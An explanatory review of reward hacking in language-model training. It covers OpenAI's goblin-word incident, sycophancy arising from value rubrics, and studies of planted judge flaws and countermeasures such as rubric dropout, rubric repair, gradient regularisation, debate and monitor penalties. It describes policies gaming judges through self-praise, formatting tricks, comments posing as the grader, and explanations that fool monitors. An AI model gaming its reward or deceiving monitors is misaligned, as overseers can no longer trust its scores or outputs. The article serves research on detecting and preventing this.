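After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The complaints led to a check of its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures in metaphors. The increase did not seem alarming, but a larger one came after GPT-5.4.

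This time the company looked at where the words appeared. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)). The personality's system prompt, which specified a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", explained part of this. But the prompt did not mention goblins, and it could not easily explain why they became more common from one model to the next.

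OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for responses to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for responses with these words. OpenAI does not say how much higher.

Comparing responses to the same task was the right test, because a method such as GRPO learns only from the differences between them. But the audit can't show that the scorer responded to the word itself. Responses with goblins may have been more playful, in which case the reward was working as intended and the model found one easy way to earn it.

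OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was given the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from one to three per 100 Nerdy responses, they might have risen from one to almost three per 10,000 other responses. Because the same weights produce every response, a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others.

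OpenAI says that later training data also strengthened the habit. The reward made goblins more common in the model's rollouts, and developers reused some of the model's output as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

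GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. That fits a loop through training data, but OpenAI does not report training a model without those examples, so it has not distinguished this route from direct spread during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these words. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the ban on irrelevant creatures appeared twice in the Codex prompt.

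The incident shows that a reward for one narrow quality can change a model's behaviour well outside the setting where developers apply it, and that deleting the reward does not remove earlier models' outputs from the training data. It reveals little about how the Nerdy reward interacted with the other signals, because OpenAI does not describe them or their weights. The company found the habit only because people noticed it, as no test score fell sharply and no training metric rose sharply.

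### One judge and 41 sets of instructions

In both incidents, OpenAI worked backwards from a finished model to the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with the reward and asked whether a judge told to favour a pleasant quality, such as empathy, would train a model to agree when it shouldn't.

The researchers started with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on real conversations between people and AI models, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate how readily each could lead to sycophancy. For each of 200 candidates, the model then compared 20 pairs of responses, one sycophantic and one appropriate, and predicted which a judge for that value would prefer. The researchers kept the values for which it predicted the sycophantic response in at least 17 of the 20 pairs. From the 50 strongest, they chose 20 that differed in meaning, including supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony.

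Each value had two rubrics, one that put it first and one that put its opposite first. With a neutral rubric, that made 41 conditions. The policy was always Llama 3.2 3B, trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, and the judge was always GPT-OSS-120B, which scored each response from 1 to 5. With 128 responses per step, each run needed 128,000 scores and the whole experiment about 5.2 million.

The team then tested every policy on about 3,300 messages written to elicit unwarranted agreement. The grader had information on how well founded each user's claim was, but not the training rubric.

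| Rubric used in training | Average rate of inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value first | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Opposite first | 36.93% |

The rubric that put the value first produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. If the rubrics made no difference, the chance of all 20 pairs favouring that direction would be about one in a million. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, with no sign of levelling off, so a longer run might have widened it further.

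The effect is consistent but small. Emphasising a value gained only about two points over the neutral rubric. In validation tests, the grader disagreed with people on roughly 8% of examples, which is more than the gap it measured. But errors that affect both policies in a pair equally can't create a gap, and the gap's steady growth during training also makes it unlikely that chance grading errors produced it.

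A bigger reservation is that many of the rubrics reward sycophancy in other words, even though Claude Opus wrote them from a prompt that did not mention it. The social-harmony rubric favours responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the user-compliance rubric favours those that "never push back or express disagreement". The experiment shows that a policy learns such instructions from a judge's scores. It is weaker evidence that an innocent request for kindness leads to sycophancy by itself, although it does show that a language model asked to define a pleasant value may define it as agreement.

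When the team repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising some, such as self-expression, increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others, such as realistic expectations or clinical precision, reduced it. The direction depended on which behaviour the rubric rewarded. For "data responsibility", the rubric that put the value first rewarded correcting errors, and its opposite rewarded going along with the user's beliefs, so emphasising the value made the policy less sycophantic.

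The rubric score was the whole reward in every run, so the experiment does not test OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4o, in which new signals weakened an old one. A direct test would train one model on a primary signal alone and then add user ratings at several weights. The Meta team's design has one advantage over a reward built from thumbs ratings because its criteria are written down. A developer could have found the instruction to leave factual errors uncorrected by reading the rubric before training began.

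## Planted judge flaws and tests of countermeasures

Researchers who plant a flaw in a judge know what to look for, unlike OpenAI in the goblin case, and can record the step at which the policy starts to exploit it. In such experiments, policies most quickly found flaws that rewarded something their better responses already often contained. In a later study of flaws that judges already had, researchers correctly predicted which one the policy would exploit first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. Countermeasures have a more mixed record. Hiding parts of the rubric, repairing the rubric in advance, steering training away from narrow peaks in the reward and adding an opponent each helped in at least one setting. But only the two rubric methods were tested with a judge's score as the reward for open-ended answers, and another language model measured their success.

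### A judge with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL with two judges. (This Wang led neither of the earlier studies by a Wang.) The first judge scores a response against its rubric. The second looks only for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and the reward is

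reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The policy learns from the total, but the researchers can follow both parts. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The team planted four biases, one per run, in favour of specific words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. It tried each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench.

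The team took gaming to begin at the first step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature passed their thresholds. It repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | step 478 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | step 301 |
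| Specific words | Instructions | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Specific words | Health | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | step 68 |

Wang and colleagues call a bias discoverable if the policy finds it early, which they attribute to how often the feature occurs in good responses. They measure this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any gaming. Suppose 20% of good responses and 30% of poor ones contain self-praise. The odds are 0.25 and 0.43, so the ratio is about 0.58. Ordinary training then discourages self-praise, and the policy takes longer to discover the bias. Training does not discourage a feature in this way if it is at least as common in good responses as in poor ones.

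Within each task, the order of the onsets matches the order of the odds ratios exactly. Chance alone would put three runs in the right order one time in six, and both sets of three one time in 36, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is. The policy never gamed the blessing bias on instructions or the layout bias on health questions, which the team attributes to the policy hardly ever producing those features there.

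A bias is exploitable if gaming spreads quickly after the onset. It spread slowly only for the layout bias. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the layout spread. The share of responses with the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

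Gaming also reduced the policy's real ability. Its HealthBench score was 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. But the damage did not always show up in scores on Arena-Hard, whose judge had also rewarded the deceptive policies at Meta. After training on instructions, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5.

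The team then built an agent to find the onset of gaming from training logs. The agent had access to prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the two parts of the reward. It compared early and late responses to identify a possible shortcut, measured how common it was, and narrowed down when its frequency began to rise sharply. Its estimates for the six onsets were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the slow layout run. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was off by a total of 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed half of the cases. Every run in this comparison contained gaming with a single planted cause, so it doesn't measure false alarms or performance on the overlapping biases of an ordinary judge.

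### Predicting which flaw comes first

A judge can have a glaring flaw that no policy ever exploits, because the policy never writes the kind of response that triggers it. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two conditions in a number they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × a

A response pattern earns about N × p × a undeserved rewards per training step, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 3% of responses and is wrongly accepted on half the problems earns about 3.8 undeserved rewards per step. One that appears in 1% of responses and is wrongly accepted on 90% of problems earns only about 2.3, though it is the worse flaw in the judge.

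The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The researchers knew of 14 patterns that fool judges, including empty answers, bare claims of being correct and text disguised as instructions to the grader. The policy almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in about 175,000 responses), so the researchers mixed them into an earlier round of fine-tuning in varying amounts. They measured and recorded exposure before training the policy with GRPO against one of seven judges. An exact checker, which had no influence on training, determined which answers were correct.

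Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked top | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's wrong acceptances alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's habits alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The team computed AUROC on 24 of the runs. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above an unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge's overall accuracy scored below 0.5 because the policy most reliably exploited one of the more accurate judges. That judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs. The model it was built from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited that model in one run of three.

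In a harder test, the team seeded only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and a single factor predicted the other. Exposure was right in all six runs, and exploitation began within the predicted range of steps each time. When the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of four runs.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, and GRPO's formula may explain why. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). That is 1.87 if the judge accepts 20% and 0.70 if it accepts 64%. On a hard problem, a response that uses a trick may be the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it strongly.

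The audit needs only about 4,000 sampled responses, roughly 5% of what one of these runs generates, and a test of the judge on each pattern. But it covers only patterns already on the list, and it predicts only which one will be exploited first. In several runs, the first pattern later gave way to another that the judge accepted more readily. Nobody has tried the audit on open-ended chat, where flattery or padding is harder to define than an empty answer.

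### Hiding parts of the rubric

In earlier experiments at Scale AI, a policy exploited its GPT-4o-mini judge while a stronger panel's scores stagnated. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also partly from Scale AI, tried to prevent this by leaving a random share of a rubric's criteria out of the reward at each step, usually 30% or 50%, while keeping at least three. The method drops the same criteria for every response to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no additional judging.

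Suppose two responses are each four points ahead of their group, one through a single four-point criterion and the other through four one-point criteria. If every criterion has an even chance of dropping out, both responses lead by two points on average. But the standard deviation of the lead is 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, so a shortcut that depends on one criterion gets a noisier signal. The team offers this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and the average signal still favours the shortcut.

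The training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the reference judge's average scores between steps 400 and 600 on HealthBench's hard questions and on research questions from the ResearchQA collection.

| Policy | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
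| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the 8B science run, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak of 67.5 would have worked much better than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires a reference judge that costs 20 times as much per token.

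Almost every figure comes from a single run. The only repeat, a second medical run with the 4B policy and 50% dropout, scored 23.1 and did not reproduce the three-point gain in the table.

Rubrics often contain several versions of one requirement. If two criteria cover the same requirement, 50% dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. So Yang and colleagues also grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which added between 0.8 and 2.8 points in the six settings. The 2.8-point gain was in the medical 4B setting and depends on which runs are compared, since grouping scored 1.1 points lower in the earlier pair of runs.

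### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout leaves the rubric's wording unchanged, but in *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Yang) revised it to try to close the rubric's gaps before any policy could exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, an attacker model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. One judge checks that the answer earns full marks, and a second, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and ends early after three without a change.

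In one of the team's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the answer got full marks until the repair added the missing check.

On nine sets of response pairs with known winners, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

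Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 real chatbot requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B, all graded by GPT-4.1. Scores on the first two benchmarks are corrected for length or style.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | HealthBench, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Original | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
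| Repaired | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

The gain over the original rubrics was smaller for Qwen3-4B, at 0.7 points on AlpacaEval. RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics, but this is stronger evidence of better rubrics than of reduced gaming. The team did not track a reference score during training to see whether it eventually fell, and calls its evidence on reward hacking indirect. The training judge and the evaluator also belong to the same model family and may share preferences.

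The repairs target omissions and vague wording in the rubric, whereas many of the errors at Scale AI came from a judge that gave credit for criteria a response had not met. More explicit criteria may also reduce those errors, since repaired rubrics raised accuracy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge too. The repairs take several model calls per round for every prompt, but they are done only once, before training. The second judge's errors can also end up in the rubric.

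### Avoiding narrow peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation changes the training algorithm and leaves both judge and rubric untouched. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that gaming often sits on a narrow peak. Odd formatting might make a judge's score jump although the answer is no better, and a slightly different response would lose the benefit. Real quality should change more gradually. Their method therefore maximises

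average reward − γ × (slope of the average reward)²

where the slope measures how fast the reward changes as the policy's weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At the same distance from the top, a peak with ten times the curvature has ten times the slope and a hundred times the penalty, which pushes training towards broader peaks. To estimate the effect, the algorithm computes the slope twice, the second time after a small shift in the weights. On the team's hardware this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step grew by about 1%.

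The test with a language-model judge used school mathematics. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was given the correct answer but was still easy to fool. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, as measured by an exact check.

| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
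| Exact check as reward, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to confuse the judge with brackets and formatting tags, and lost nearly all its ability. Gradient regularisation prevented this, but a gap with the exact check remained.

The method also helped when the reward combined two rules, one for the right answer and one for the right format, neither of which could be gamed by itself. Without regularisation, the 0.5B policy concentrated on the format, which is easier, and solved 52.1% of problems. With regularisation, it followed the format slightly less well but solved 56.2%.

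For open-ended requests, Ackermann and colleagues used a conventional reward model rather than a judge. A three-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularisation beat the reference answers in 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% with a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano made those comparisons and had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the result shows only better agreement with GPT-4.1 Nano.

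Some flaws, such as a judge's preference for longer answers across the board, create a broad slope rather than a narrow peak. The team warns that its method could even favour regions that are flat but wrong, although the team did not see this in its experiments.

### An opponent for the policy

Google DeepMind's debate training helps the judge find mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one policy plays two roles. As Alice it solves a problem, and as Bob it argues that Alice's solution is wrong. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Both roles improve together, while the judge stays frozen.

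Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, compare Bob to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the truth. Users of the finished model would see only Alice's first answer, so Bob may exaggerate or even lie as long as his pressure makes Alice's answers better.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the problems were competition-style mathematics. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or as Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Using an exact checker as the reward gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the checker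 ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)).

The stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But part of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained Alice's solutions on only half of each batch, which could delay gaming but would not easily explain the higher peak.

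Bob also gamed the judge. In early runs with no limit on critique length, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but risked cutting off sound explanations of subtle errors. Bob still used bold type and capitals, and quibbled over the wording of problems. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably game the judge unless developers restrict them. They also report that in a concurrent study on easier problems, accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

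Debate was most useful with a poor judge. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, letting Alice reply to Bob restored accuracy nearly to the level of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The reply did not help the normal judge.

### Penalising what a monitor catches

A developer can also deduct reward when a monitor detects gaming. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this on medical chat and other tasks. In the medical task, patients suggested their own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong diagnosis, so Qwen3-4B learned to be sycophantic.

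One monitor was a judge and the other was a probe, a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activity. In a straightforward setup, the judge helped somewhat and the probe did not help. The researchers then made both monitors more sensitive and replaced hard questions with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge, and discarded the responses that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by about 22 points with the probe and 23 with the judge, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Agreement with the physicians hardly changed.

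A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will work. In the team's programming experiments, artificial monitors that were right 70% of the time, with random errors, did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The policy couldn't learn to exploit random errors, but it learned to fool the real judge with explanations and reassuring comments. That judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, and three other judges that played no part in training did almost as badly.

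### What each method needs and who measured it

| Method | Tested on | What it adds | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | medical and science questions | nothing beyond the usual rubric and judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RubricArmor | general chat | several model calls per prompt, before training | GPT-4.1 |
| Gradient regularisation, with a judge | school mathematics | a second slope calculation per update | exact answers |
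| Gradient regularisation, with a reward model | general chat | the same | GPT-4.1 Nano |
| Debate | competition mathematics | critiques, more training steps, word limits | exact answers |
| Monitor | medical chat | a capable second judge or a trained probe | physicians' reference answers |

None of the first four methods needs a stronger training judge. They act on different parts of training, so a developer could combine them, or add panels of judges, constraints on each score or a stopping signal such as the self-internalization gap. None of these studies tested such a combination. Rubric Dropout and gradient regularisation are the cheapest to try, but the evidence for them differs greatly. Dropout gained a few points, as scored by another model, while gradient regularisation produced large gains in correct answers.

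The largest and clearest effects come from mathematics, where an exact check exposed the gaming. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest extending debate to open-ended tasks by using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. Such a judge would have caught the decline in Scale AI's runs, but the policies at Meta fooled one, so people would also need to read some of the answers.
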